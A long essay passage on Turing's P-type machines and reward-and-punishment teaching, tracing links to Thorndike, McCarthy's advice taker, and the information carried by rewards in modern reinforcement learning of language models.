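By moment 14, all three teachable lines have tentative entries. A single reward now would complete the machine's education. It would then repeat the pattern ABB as long as the teacher kept the sense line at 0. If the teacher switched the line to 1, the machine would produce only A once it next reached situation 4.

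### Two faults in the rules

That final reward also shows a fault in the scheme. Suppose the teacher likes the double B at moments 13 and 14 and rewards the machine. The double B came from the guess on line 3, but the reward also fixes the guesses on lines 1 and 2, which the machine made at moments 8 and 9. The extra entries do little harm in this small machine. In a machine with hundreds of teachable lines, one reward would make every tentative guess permanent, however old or irrelevant to what the teacher liked. Pain likewise erases good guesses along with bad ones. Researchers now use the term *credit assignment problem* for the difficulty of working out which earlier choices deserve the reward. Turing's 1950 definition improves on the P-type by limiting the punishment signal to events that "shortly preceded" it.

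The other fault is that pain has no effect on a definite entry. If the teacher had given pleasure by mistake after moment 7, line 3 would have become D0 and line 1 would have become D1. The machine would then have produced BABABAB permanently. More pain would not have helped, and neither would the sense line, because the machine consults it only in situation 4, which it would never have reached.

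This seems to be an oversight in the particular rules, because in the general description before them Turing wanted pain to make even fixed features change or become random again. By the standard of his 1950 paper, a pain signal is not a punishment when all the entries involved are definite, since the machine is just as likely to repeat what it did. Turing also wrote in that paper that learned processes never produce completely certain results, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". Definite entries do produce certain results, and a machine following his rules cannot unlearn them. An easy repair would be to let pain turn D into T, so that two punishments in a row could erase a definite entry, but Turing did not suggest one.

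### The experiment on paper

Turing wanted to train a P-type machine into a universal machine like the one he had described in 1936. He thought this was probably possible with the basic design, but not easy, because the memory units were scattered at random through the table and someone would have to organise them into a usable store. He therefore gave the machine an external memory.

This memory began with a ring of 64 squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. The machine could read one square at a time, change its digit, and move round the ring in either direction. The digits in the 32 even-numbered squares together selected one place in a main memory of 2³² binary digits (about 4.3 billion), and the machine could then read or overwrite the digit there. The machine also had three memory units, three sense lines for the teacher's use and six other visible actions, and Turing suggested a thousand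 situations. Presumably he wrote down only the small part of the main memory he was using. He admitted that this machine started with considerably more organisation than an A-type network.

Turing began the teaching with a long period of continuous pain, meant to keep the machine from settling into a routine rather than to correct it. The pain erased each tentative entry as soon as the machine made it, so the teachable lines went on choosing at random. Turing varied the sense lines and recorded the visible actions for some thousands of moments, until he could tell at any time which situation the machine was in. He had to name the situations himself, since an observer never sees their numbers. He then repeated the process with less punishment to find which situations depended on the sense lines. With more difficulty, he also found the ones that depended on the memory units. He now had the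 machine's whole table, with every teachable entry still uncertain.

Next, he worked out which entries should be 0 and which should be 1 to make the machine universal, and only then began to correct it. He let the machine wander at random, giving it pain for wrong choices and pleasure for right ones. He recommended punishing irrelevant choices as well, since otherwise the machine might get trapped in a loop of situations unrelated to the task.

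A teacher who works like this can avoid both faults in the rules. If the teacher responds to every choice immediately, the machine never has more than one tentative entry, so a reward cannot make the wrong entry permanent. A teacher who already has the finished table also has no reason to reward a mistake, so never needs to undo one.

Each instruction for the finished machine had 128 digits, in four groups of 32, and each group specified a place in the main memory. The machine took the digits *p* and *q* from the first two places, put 1 − *pq* in the third, and took its next instruction from the fourth. Every unit of an A-type network also computes 1 − *pq*. Turing thought the finished machine was universal, though with rather fewer facilities than the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory.

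### Why the result disappointed him

Turing called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing" because it was too unlike the way people teach a child. It involved punishing the machine without a break for several thousand moments to draw up a plan of its workings. In 1950, he wrote that he had taught a child machine a few things, but that his method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to be really successful. Copeland and Proudfoot identify that machine as a P-type. They judge that the experiments failed to find general ways of teaching, since the method required considerable intelligence from the trainer.

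The criticism is fair. Turing had shown that two signals are enough to install a table the teacher has already worked out, but not that they are enough to teach a machine when the teacher, like most parents, knows only what good behaviour looks like.

In the 1952 BBC discussion, Turing said that the machine learned so slowly that he had needed to intervene a great deal to get any results. Jefferson, the brain surgeon, asked whether Turing or the machine was learning, and Turing supposed that they both were.

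Turing hoped to see a P-type machine that had been taught to add use its adding routine when later trained to multiply by repeated addition. He could picture in some detail how this might happen, but he could not run experiments on a large enough scale to see it. He also suspected that a P-type machine without the tidy external memory would learn complicated and irregular rules, much as people learn irregular verbs without being able to state the rule. Checking this would have taken painstaking work, and he found the paper experiments too laborious to continue.

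Much later, Ovi Chris Rouly built P-type machines in software and hardware. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes a simulated mouse that had to find food in an eight-cornered enclosure by following a smell. The mouse's own needs supplied the signals instead of a teacher, and satisfying a need counted as pleasure. Rouly also gave the machine a library of ready-made behaviours to choose from, which Turing's design did not have. Of 255 mice that could smell but not learn, none survived. Of 255 with a P-type controller, most also failed, after an average of 2,870 movements, and a few did slightly better. Three were still going at 20,000 movements, when Rouly stopped them for lack of time.

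Three successes in 255 are unlikely to be chance alone, given how far they outlasted the rest, but they don't make this a reliable way to teach. The survivors had learned to stay near the food and not explore the enclosure. This was sensible, but it is also what one would expect from a machine that makes its first successful guesses permanent. Rouly later built a robot rodent that had to find its own battery charger, as well as simulated bugs with four P-type machines each, and concluded that the P-type is little more than a hill-climber, a program that keeps moving in whichever direction seems better.

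### Learning as a search

The P-type machine acts at random whenever it has no instruction, and in 1950 Turing argued more generally for building chance into a learning machine. He regarded learning as a search for behaviour that would satisfy the teacher or meet some other criterion. He illustrated two ways of searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and work upwards, or pick numbers at random until one works.

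The only answer is 81, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. Working upwards from 51 finds it on the 31st trial. There are 149 numbers to choose from, so picking at random, without remembering which ones have failed, takes 149 trials on average. The orderly method wins easily. It is a little lucky that 81 comes early, but even if the answer could be anywhere in the range, the orderly method would need only 75 trials on average. (Anyone who notices that the answer must be a perfect square has only seven numbers to try.)

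The puzzle therefore does not favour random search, but Turing's argument does not depend on it. He pointed out that repeating a failed guess matters little when there are several solutions, and that an orderly search may first have to work through an enormous block of candidates that contains no solution. Suppose ten of the 149 numbers were solutions. Random picking would find one in about 15 trials on average, wherever they were. An orderly search would take about 14 on average if the solutions were scattered at random, but 140 if they were the numbers from 190 to 199. Turing thought learning resembles the case with many solutions, since a great many forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher.

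Random search also removes the need to record failures. This helps only a little with numbers, because a searcher going through them in order has to remember only the last one tried. It helps more with behaviour, which has no obvious order. Turing observed that evolution also searches at random, and has no means of recording which combinations of genes have already been tried.

However, random guessing depends on the teacher being able to tell a good guess from a bad one straight away. If a P-type machine has 100 teachable lines that matter, each with two possible settings and only one correct, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill in the table, or about 10³⁰. If the teacher judged only finished tables, the machine would almost certainly never find the right one. If the teacher corrects every guess as it happens, each line takes two guesses on average, and the whole table takes about 200.

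In the 1952 discussion with Turing, Newman described a simple way for a machine to learn without a teacher. The Manchester computer would receive a chess problem in which White can force mate in two moves. It would pick White's first move at random and analyse everything that could follow. If the move failed, the machine would print it as a wrong move and stop. If the move worked, the machine would print the solution and replace the instruction in its programme to choose at random with an instruction to try that move. The next time somebody started it, it would give the answer at once, even though the programmer had never known it. This is much like a P-type machine with a single teachable line and the rules of chess in place of the teacher. A permanent entry does no harm here, because the solution to a chess problem does not change.

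In his talk of about 1951, Turing recommended giving each machine a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in its choices, so that its experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. An experimenter could also fake some of the digits to steer the machine's development. If the experimenter faked ten choices and the machine did well, about one unfaked machine in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would make the same choices by chance and should develop as far. Turing warned that this estimate could not be exact, because "degree of development" is a matter of opinion and the faked machine might also have been lucky in its other choices.

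### Two keys for the schoolmaster

In the same talk, Turing imagined a more flexible pupil, a machine that converses by typewriter and spends most of its time playing chess, Go and possibly bridge. Its memory is a chronological list of everything people have said to it, everything it has said, and every move it has made. One index to this list might give the times each word came up, and another might give patterns of pieces that have appeared on the Go board. To make a choice, the machine looks up features of the present situation, finds what it did in similar situations, and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. If the records conflict, it could at first use a crude rule such as following the majority.

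A child machine needs some way to tell a good outcome from a bad one. Turing compared this to the psychologists' "pleasure principle" and wrote that it was very difficult to see how to proceed without it. He proposed that the schoolmaster operate two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

This design recovers from a teacher's mistakes more easily than the P-type. If the teacher carelessly rewards a bad move, the move stays in the memory, but later failures can outvote it. However, the child programme must be longer, since somebody has to write the memory, the first indexes and the voting rule.

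Turing expected the schoolmaster to use the keys less over time. The machine would learn to recognise other conditions as desirable or undesirable because they had so often accompanied pleasure or pain. Some of the schoolmaster's expressions of anger might become "so ominous that they could never be overlooked", and he would no longer need to "apply the cane". A P-type machine could not learn this, since only the two original signals can confirm or erase its entries. Turing did not explain how the new machine would form the associations.

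### Thorndike's law and reinforcement learning

Psychologists had described learning in similar terms long before Turing. Edward Thorndike stated his "law of effect" in 1911, in a passage quoted in *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020). If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the connection between the situation and the response strengthens, and the animal is more likely to respond that way again in that situation. Discomfort weakens the connection. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

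Turing's 1950 definition is close to Thorndike's law, but it leaves out satisfaction and discomfort. The P-type machine differs more. It also attaches responses to situations, but an entry in its table changes from tentative to definite in one step, whereas Thorndike's connections strengthen or weaken gradually. Pain also cannot weaken a definite entry, while Thorndike thought discomfort could weaken an old habit. Turing did not cite Thorndike, so it is hard to say whether he had the law in mind or was thinking about how adults treat children.

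Reinforcement learning is the modern field closest to Turing's scheme. Its standard reference, according to the computing society ACM, is the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who won the society's Turing Award. Sutton and Barto (2018) trace the field mainly to two long-separate lines of research. One was the study of trial-and-error learning, which began with animals. The other was the mathematics of optimal control, which deals with how to steer a system so that it does as well as possible over time. They include Turing's pleasure–pain system among the earliest ideas for getting a computer to learn by trial and error.

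Turing's idea of teaching machines by reward and punishment was early but probably not influential. The 1948 report remained unpublished for twenty years, and Rouly found that the P-type design went largely unused for more than fifty. However, Donald Michie, who had talked with Turing about child machines during the war, later built machines that learned from reward and punishment. Sutton and Barto came to the subject by another route. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, they recalled that their first project explored the hypothesis that individual neurons are hedonists, which try to get pleasure and avoid pain. Barto called it "kind of a crazy idea", because people at the time treated neurons as logic gates. In 1948, Turing had used logic gates as the units of his A-type machines and pleasure and pain signals in a separate design, the P-type, where they act on the machine's table.

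The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *Of Mice, Men, and Machines* explains Turing's pleasure and pain as a numerical reward signal, such as a high number for a robot vacuum cleaner that returns quickly to its station. This describes reinforcement learning well, but it makes Turing's machine sound more modern than it was, because his teacher gave pleasure, gave pain or did nothing, and the signals did not vary in size.

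Numbers allow a machine to learn gradually. Copeland and Proudfoot consider small adjustments the key to the later success of training methods for networks, because they let the machine approach the right settings smoothly, and they note that Turing seems not to have considered them. A simple reinforcement-learning program might keep an estimate of how good each response is and update it after every trial:

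new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

If a response earns a reward of 1 a hundred times in a row, its estimate will be almost 1. If it then earns nothing ten times in a row, the estimate falls to about 0.35, and the program will probably have begun choosing a different response. In a P-type machine, a single reward would have fixed the response, and ten later punishments would not have changed it.

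Reward also affects the machines differently. A reinforcement-learning program changes its behaviour to collect more reward. A P-type machine does not pursue pleasure, and receiving it only stops the machine from changing. Rouly adds that many reinforcement-learning programs have states that correspond to conditions in the world, such as a position in a maze, whereas a P-type machine's do not. Its situations are only line numbers in its own table.

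The angry schoolmaster of 1951 has a closer modern counterpart in *temporal-difference learning*, where a program learns from changes in its own predictions of reward without waiting for the reward itself. Sutton and Barto trace this method partly to what psychologists call secondary reinforcers, things that have accompanied food or pain so often that they come to work as rewards or punishments. Suppose that the cane counts as −1, and that the program starts each estimate at 0 and moves it halfway towards the value of what happens next. After three frowns that each lead to the cane, its estimate for a frown is −0.875. If it then does something that brings a frown but no cane, its estimate for that action drops to about −0.44.

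This partly matches Turing's prediction. But because no caning followed the last frown, the program also moves its estimate for frowns halfway back to zero. After a few more frowns without a caning, frowns would have almost no effect, so the teacher would have to use the pain key from time to time.

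## Why rewards are not enough: language, orders and obedience

In 1950, Turing wrote that rewards and punishments "can at best be a part of the teaching process". He reasoned that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is, roughly speaking, no greater than the number of rewards and punishments. His example was a child learning to recite "Casabianca", Felicia Hemans's poem about a boy on a burning warship. The child "would probably feel very sore indeed" if it could discover the words only by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no".

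### The first line of "Casabianca"

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most one *bit*, the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Twenty answers can therefore pick out one thing from 2²⁰, or about a million. The poem's first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. To a pupil who knows only the alphabet, each letter could be any of 26, so there are 26²⁷ possible lines (about 1.6 × 10³⁸). The information needed to pick out the right one is:

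27 × log₂ 26 = 27 × 4.70 = 126.9 bits

The teacher must therefore give at least 127 signals for one line, and the poem has forty lines.

To need so few questions, the pupil has to rule out half of the remaining possibilities with each one, for example by asking whether the letter is in the first half of the alphabet. About half of the answers would be "no", so the pupil would receive about 64 blows. A less clever pupil who asked whether the first letter is A, then whether it is B, and so on, would need 318 questions for the same line and receive 291 blows.

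Turing was right to say "roughly speaking", because a teacher can also inform a pupil by doing nothing. Suppose the pupil recites the alphabet and the teacher gives a reward only at the right letter. The pupil then learns the whole line from 27 rewards, far fewer than 127. The rest of the information comes from the 291 times the teacher stayed silent, since each silence rules out a letter. The limit still holds if it includes every occasion when the teacher could have given a signal. The teacher of a P-type machine can choose between pleasure, pain and nothing at every moment, so each moment can carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.

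A pupil who knows some English needs fewer signals, because English is partly predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, estimated how much information a letter carries for readers with different amounts of knowledge. He submitted the paper a month before Turing's appeared. The last column of this table applies his estimates to the first line of "Casabianca".

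| What the pupil knows about English | Bits per letter | Bits for 27 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Only the alphabet | 4.70 | 127 |
| How common each letter is | 4.14 | 112 |
| How common each pair of letters is | 3.56 | 96 |
| How common each group of three letters is | 3.3 | 89 |
| How common each word is | 2.62 | 71 |
| Patterns extending over as many as 100 letters | About 1 | About 27 |

The last estimate comes from an experiment much like Turing's imaginary lesson, except that wrong guesses were not punished with blows. Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar text one character at a time, and said only whether each guess was right. In one passage of 102 letters and spaces, the person guessed 79 characters correctly on the first try, and only eight took more than five guesses.

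Shannon calculated from such results that a character of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and in 1978 Cover and King used a gambling method to lower the upper figure to 1.25 (Teahan and Cleary, 1996, *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*). The first line of "Casabianca" has 33 characters, including spaces, so Shannon's range gives 20 to 43 bits for the line. The true number is probably near the top of this range or above it, because Shannon found poetry harder to guess than ordinary prose, and a pupil starting a poem has no earlier lines to go on.

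These savings depend on what the pupil already knows. A pupil who knew a million poems by heart could in principle identify "Casabianca" with twenty questions, but would have had to learn the poems some other way.

Turing's argument gives only the smallest number of signals that could be enough. Muggleton connects it with computational learning theory, which dates from 1984 and studies how many examples a learner needs. One of its standard results is that a learner choosing among *H* possible rules will probably find a good one after this many random examples, if one of the rules is correct and the learner picks any rule that fits them all:

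number of examples = (ln *H* + ln (1/δ)) ÷ ε

Here ε is the error rate the learner will accept and δ is the risk of doing worse. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, an error rate of 10 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent, about 720 examples are enough. The learner would need at least 100 yes-or-no answers to identify the rule exactly, however well it chose its questions.

### Channels without pleasure or pain

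Turing concluded that the teacher needs some "unemotional" channels as well. Proudfoot connects these with the sense lines of the P-type machine. The version that Turing trained on paper had three, so it could receive three binary digits at each moment. The teacher could have sent it the first line of "Casabianca" in 43 moments without punishing it.

However, to recite a line of poetry it has received, a machine must also know what to do with the digits. Turing proposed using rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, sent through the unemotional channels. The teacher could then use the language for most of the teaching, with far fewer rewards and punishments.

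Turing gave no figures for the saving, but a small example shows how large it could be. Suppose a machine has 26 input keys and must learn which letter each one stands for. There are 26! ways to match keys to letters (about 4 × 10²⁶), so the teacher needs at least 89 signals, fewer than the 127 for the first line of the poem. Once the machine has learned the keys, the teacher can dictate the other thirty-nine lines, or any other text, without another reward. The example somewhat overstates the saving, because a machine that also had to learn that keys stand for letters, and that it should write them down, would need many more signals.

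Turing thought a machine could be educated without a normal body or a normal school. It would have no legs, so nobody could ask it to fill the coal scuttle, and he expected other children to make fun of it if it went to school. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months and learned words from her teacher, Anne Sullivan, who spelled them into her hand. For Turing, her case showed that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. The teacher needs the pupil's replies to find out what the pupil has understood.

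Keller's education is good evidence that a pupil can learn without sight or hearing, but weaker evidence that a machine could learn with only a keyboard and a printer. Keller could touch, taste, smell and walk around, and she had seen and heard for a year and a half before her illness. In the best-known episode of her education, Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. A machine with only a keyboard would have received just the word.

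Proudfoot recounts that Turing considered learning languages the most human of the activities a machine might take up, but thought it depended too much on sense organs and on moving around. A small symbolic language for giving orders avoids much of this difficulty, since its words can refer to things inside the machine. In 1950 Turing also suggested giving a machine good sense organs and trying to teach it English by pointing to things and naming them.

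### How an order becomes an action

The child machine with built-in logic carries out any imperative that it classes as "well established". Turing illustrated how an order could reach that status with the example of a teacher who tells the machine to do its homework.

| Step | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine records "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" as a fact | The order has arrived |
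| 2 | It finds "Everything that teacher says is true" | This is already in the store as a fact |
| 3 | It classes "Do your homework now" as well established | This follows from steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | It starts its homework | Its makers built it to act on well-established imperatives |

The fourth step differs from the others because the machine is no longer reasoning. Without the built-in link to action, it could conclude that it should do its homework, then conclude that it should act on that conclusion, and keep drawing such conclusions without ever starting the homework. The teacher cannot supply the link by telling the machine more facts.

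The derivation involves no reward, but the machine must have got the premise "Everything that teacher says is true" from somewhere. Turing did not say whether its makers would program it in or its teacher would instil it by reward and punishment.

A strict logician would object to step 3 because an order is neither true nor false, so a rule about true statements does not apply to it. Turing was not trying to satisfy "the most exacting logicians", and giving the machine another rule, to do whatever the teacher orders, would easily fix the problem. It would also separate obeying the teacher from believing the teacher, which Turing's premise combines.

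Combining them causes trouble when the teacher makes a mistake. Suppose the teacher says that 7 × 8 is 54, and the machine calculates that it is not. Its store now contains both "7 × 8 is 54" and "7 × 8 is not 54". In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. From the first statement, the machine can infer that "either 7 × 8 is 54, or erase your store" is well established. The second statement rules out the first alternative, which leaves the order to erase the store. If the machine treats imperatives like other propositions, as it does in the homework example, it will then erase its store even though nobody told it to.

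A teacher who says "Some of what I say is false" contradicts the premise that everything the teacher says is true, just as a teacher who makes a mistake does. If the remark is true, the teacher sometimes says false things, and if it is false, the remark itself is an example.

The machine could avoid some of this by classing the teacher's arithmetic under another of Turing's labels for propositions, "statements given by an authority", and using its own calculation instead. But if it classed the teacher's orders the same way, it would never class them as well established, and so would never do its homework. The makers would have to decide how much weight to give the teacher's word on each kind of subject, which makes the child programme longer.

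An impostor would exploit step 1, because the machine receives only symbols and needs some justification for recording that the *teacher* sent them. If it treats anyone who uses the keyboard as the teacher, a classmate can take over its teaching. A password would keep the classmate out, but it would not help if the real teacher lied. The machine could detect a lie only by comparing it with something it had learned from another source.

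Conflicting orders are another problem. If the teacher says "Do your homework now" and then "Go to bed now", the machine will class both orders as well established and try to carry out both. The teacher could add that later orders cancel earlier ones, but the machine would need some way for one imperative to block another. Turing seems to have assumed such a mechanism, since his example of an imperative that tells the machine to avoid dangerous classes can work only if the machine checks for prohibitions before it acts. The machine also needs a way to determine when an order expires, since "Do your homework now" will still be in its store the next morning.

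Turing did not discuss these cases, and he offered the homework example as an illustration, not a finished design. None of the problems looks impossible to solve, but an obedient machine would need much more than a rule to trust its teacher, and the extra rules would have to come from its makers or from further lessons.

### Advice about how to reason

A machine without limbs can carry out only rather intellectual orders. Turing thought some of the most important would tell it which rules of logic to apply first. At each stage of an argument, logic permits a huge number of steps, most of them useless. From "Socrates is a man" one may infer "Socrates is a man or the moon is made of cheese", and then keep adding alternatives forever. A reasoner who does this makes no logical mistakes but never reaches a useful conclusion. Turing called such a reasoner "footling", meaning occupied with trifles,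 and contrasted it with a brilliant reasoner, who follows the same rules but chooses better steps.

One of Turing's examples was an order to use "the syllogism in Barbara" whenever Socrates is mentioned. Barbara is the medieval name for arguments of the form "all men are mortal, all Greeks are men, so all Greeks are mortal". Another example was an order not to use a method once the machine has proved that another is faster.

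Advice like this can save a great deal of work. Suppose a proof takes eight steps and the rules allow ten choices at each step. A blind search may have to try 10⁸ sequences. If the teacher's advice rules out all but two choices at each step, only 2⁸, or 256, sequences remain. In this proof, the advice provides about 19 bits of information, so a teacher limited to yes-or-no signals would have to give at least 19 of them to narrow the search as much. The machine can also use the advice again in the next proof.

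Bad advice of this kind is also less dangerous than a false statement. The machine may waste time or miss a proof, but it will not reach a false conclusion, because every step it takes is still valid. The exception is the warning about dangerous classes, which is meant to keep a rough system of logic free of contradictions, so a mistake in it could lead the machine into a fallacy.

### Discipline

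In 1948 Turing called a machine's reliable obedience to instructions *discipline*. In a passage quoted by Proudfoot, he proposed starting with a machine that has little discipline and modifying it until it produces "definite reactions to certain commands", which he said would be only the beginning.

The universal machine is the extreme case of discipline. It has no common sense and obeys ridiculous orders as readily as sensible ones. When Turing tried to turn a P-type machine into a universal machine, he was therefore trying to give it as much discipline as a machine can have.

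Turing thought an infant's mind had to acquire some form of discipline to become intelligent, because proper communication is impossible without it. A teacher can do little with a language if the pupil reacts to the same word differently every time. But discipline alone does not make a machine intelligent, because somebody else still has to work out the orders. Turing called whatever else intelligence requires *initiative*.

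"Casabianca" is about this problem, though Turing may have chosen it only because schoolchildren had to learn it. The boy will not leave the burning deck until his father tells him to. The order to stay no longer makes sense, but he does not know that his father is dead, and nobody is left to cancel it.

### McCarthy's advice taker

In the late 1950s, McCarthy designed a program that resembles the part of Turing's child machine that obeys orders. *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) describes the *advice taker*, which would store statements in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. Some conclusions would be imperative sentences, and whenever the program deduced one, it would carry out the corresponding action. Turing's homework example works the same way, but the resemblance alone does not show that McCarthy got the idea from Turing.

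McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve the program's behaviour just by telling it things, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked inside. He argued that a program that is to learn something "must first be capable of being told it". His example was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which could learn how much weight to give to various features of a position. McCarthy argued that no existing or proposed method could have discovered a principle as abstract as "the opposition", which concerns who is forced to give way when pieces face each other. He knew of no way to express such an abstraction except in language.

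McCarthy also compared orders with descriptions. Programmers mostly give a computer a sequence of orders, while people mostly describe the situation to each other and add a few orders about what they want. He thought orders had two advantages: a machine can carry them out faster, and they do not require it to know anything beforehand. Descriptions let the machine use what it already knows and draw further conclusions. Their sequence matters less, so a teacher can add an afterthought, and the teacher needs to know less about the machine's present state. The homework example also depends on a description, since the order leads to action only through the statement that the teacher's words are true.

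Earlier theorem-proving programs, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, had their methods for choosing good steps written into the program. McCarthy wanted to state these methods in the advice taker's own language, where a teacher could change them. Turing's imperatives about the order of reasoning would also have let a teacher change how the machine chose its steps.

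McCarthy's definition of common sense fits this design. He said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide range of immediate consequences from what it knows and what people tell it. This ability would help with some ridiculous orders. A program that knew the deck was on fire, and that fire kills people, could deduce that staying there was fatal, but it would still need a rule for deciding whether to obey an order to stay.

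Muggleton classes McCarthy's proposal as logic without learning, and therefore as a form of direct programming. This is fair to the early versions, which were supposed to do only what people told them. But McCarthy ultimately wanted a program that learned from experience as effectively as people do, and he hoped that it might eventually be possible to tell the advice taker how to do this. Turing would have used rewards to train the machine to obey orders given in a language, while McCarthy would have built in the language first and used it to teach the machine to learn.

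### How much a reward tells a language model

Turing's limit now affects the makers of language models in practice. These models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. During pre-training, a model predicts each token of a text and then learns from the correct one. In reinforcement learning, the model may write many thousands of tokens and then receive one reward for a correct answer or none for a wrong one.

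The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. His calculation resembles Shannon's. Choosing one token from about 100,000 takes around 16 bits, or about 11 if the model accounts for how common each token is. Once pre-training is well under way, the model predicts the next token well enough that it carries only about 3 bits.

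| Training | Tokens per signal | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training | 1 | About 16 bits |
| Most of pre-training | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks that take people an hour or more | More than 1,000,000 | Less than 0.000001 bits |

Companies rarely publish the lengths of their training tasks, so the last two rows rest partly on Ord's estimates. They also assume that each reward carries a full bit, which is true only if the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the most it can learn from one attempt is:

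−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits

This comes to 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10 per cent and 0.08 bits at 1 per cent. A model learns little when an attempt ends the way nearly all its attempts do, whether in success or failure.

John Schulman and colleagues reached similar figures in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the model itself unchanged. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could have provided at most about 320,000 bits. Training even the smallest add-on, with about 3 million adjustable numbers, worked as well as training the whole model, which had about 8 billion. This is what one would expect if the rewards carry little information, though other explanations are possible, since a small change to a model can have large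 effects on its behaviour.

Thinking Machines also worked out a figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Its training had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. That is about 5.3 million attempts, and so at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte.

Rewards can turn a language model that is mediocre at mathematics into a good one, even though they carry little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten steps. The essay offers the speculative explanation that nearly all the information in the rewards concerns the task. Pre-training supplies far more information, but most of it is about the wording of texts and has little to do with solving the problem. As support, the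 essay notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than rewarding success, even though imitation lets the model learn from every token.

The explanation depends on what the model has already learned. A pre-trained model is like the pupil who knows a million poems and needs only a few answers to find the right one. The essay accepts that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch, because that would take far too many bits. It also describes how developers now give models extra training on examples similar to the task, so that the models succeed often enough to learn from the rewards. Earlier programs that learned video games without anything like pre-training needed enormous amounts of play to master games that a person can pick up in minutes.

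Ord made several of these qualifications himself. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn in either kind of training. Much of the text on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little value, while knowing whether one has succeeded is nearly always useful. Teachers can also give marks for partial success. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubted that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it. He worried most that reinforcement learning would make models very good at the tasks they practised without improving them much at anything else.

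Turing's limit therefore holds even for modern methods, but it applies only to what a pupil can learn from the rewards themselves, not to what it already knows, observes or works out for itself. Newman's chess program, for example, needed no teacher to find the right move.

The limit also matters less when signals are easy to produce. Turing imagined a schoolmaster delivering every blow. A schoolmaster giving one signal a second for eight hours a day would need about six months to give 5.3 million. A computer can mark answers to mathematics problems much faster. But this works only for tasks where a program can recognise a good answer, and somebody has to write or train that program.

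## What the teacher does not know, and what the pupil adds

The teacher can tell the pupil only so much through reward and punishment, and doesn't learn much about the pupil either. In 1950 Turing considered it important that people who teach a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, though they may still be able to predict roughly how it will behave.

Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where a programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and succeeds only with difficulty. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, his BBC talk of May 1951, he compared preparing a calculation to planning a military operation, and said that mathematicians are more pleased the less doubt there is about what will happen.

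Turing expected the teacher to know least about what was happening inside the machine during its later education, if its child programme was of "well-tried design". He did not say why, but two reasons seem likely. The makers of a new design have to look inside it to find its faults, but once it works reliably they can teach it without looking. Each lesson also adds something to the store that nobody wrote. Even if Turing could read and understand ten thousand digits a day, ten times as many as he wrote in a day, he would need about 270 years to read a full store of 10⁹ digits, and the pupil would keep changing it as he read.

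The machine still follows its rules. Anyone who knew a digital computer's complete table, present state and inputs could work out everything it would do. This is possible because digital computers lack a sensitivity that Turing observed in the physical world, where moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. The difficulty is the amount of work, since even the Manchester machine had about 2¹⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

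A teacher can predict what the five-situation P-type machine will do without understanding it, but only in circumstances like those the teacher has already seen. Once the machine is alternating between situations 3 and 1, a teacher who sees BABABAB can safely predict another A. Switching the sense line at this point changes nothing, because the machine uses that line only in situation 4, which it has not yet reached. The teacher would naturally conclude that the line does nothing. But if a pain signal later sends the machine to situation 4, the line will determine whether it produces A repeatedly or moves on.

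### Why Turing was not worried

In the *Mind* paper, Turing used the teacher's ignorance to challenge the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, which he wrote "appears strange in face of this". He pointed out that most possible programmes would make a computer do something that looks senseless or random. A machine can therefore easily do what nobody ordered, but making it do so intelligently is hard. He supposed that intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of a calculation, without becoming random or falling into pointless loops.

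Early in the paper, Turing wanted his definition of "machine" to include one that engineers had built by largely experimental methods and could not satisfactorily describe. He then admitted only digital computers to the imitation game. An educated child machine would fit both descriptions, because its makers would know the computer and the child programme completely but would hardly know the adult programme that education produced.

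In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said we should be pleased when a machine surprises us, as we are when a pupil does something nobody explicitly taught them. He compared giving a machine orders to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination.

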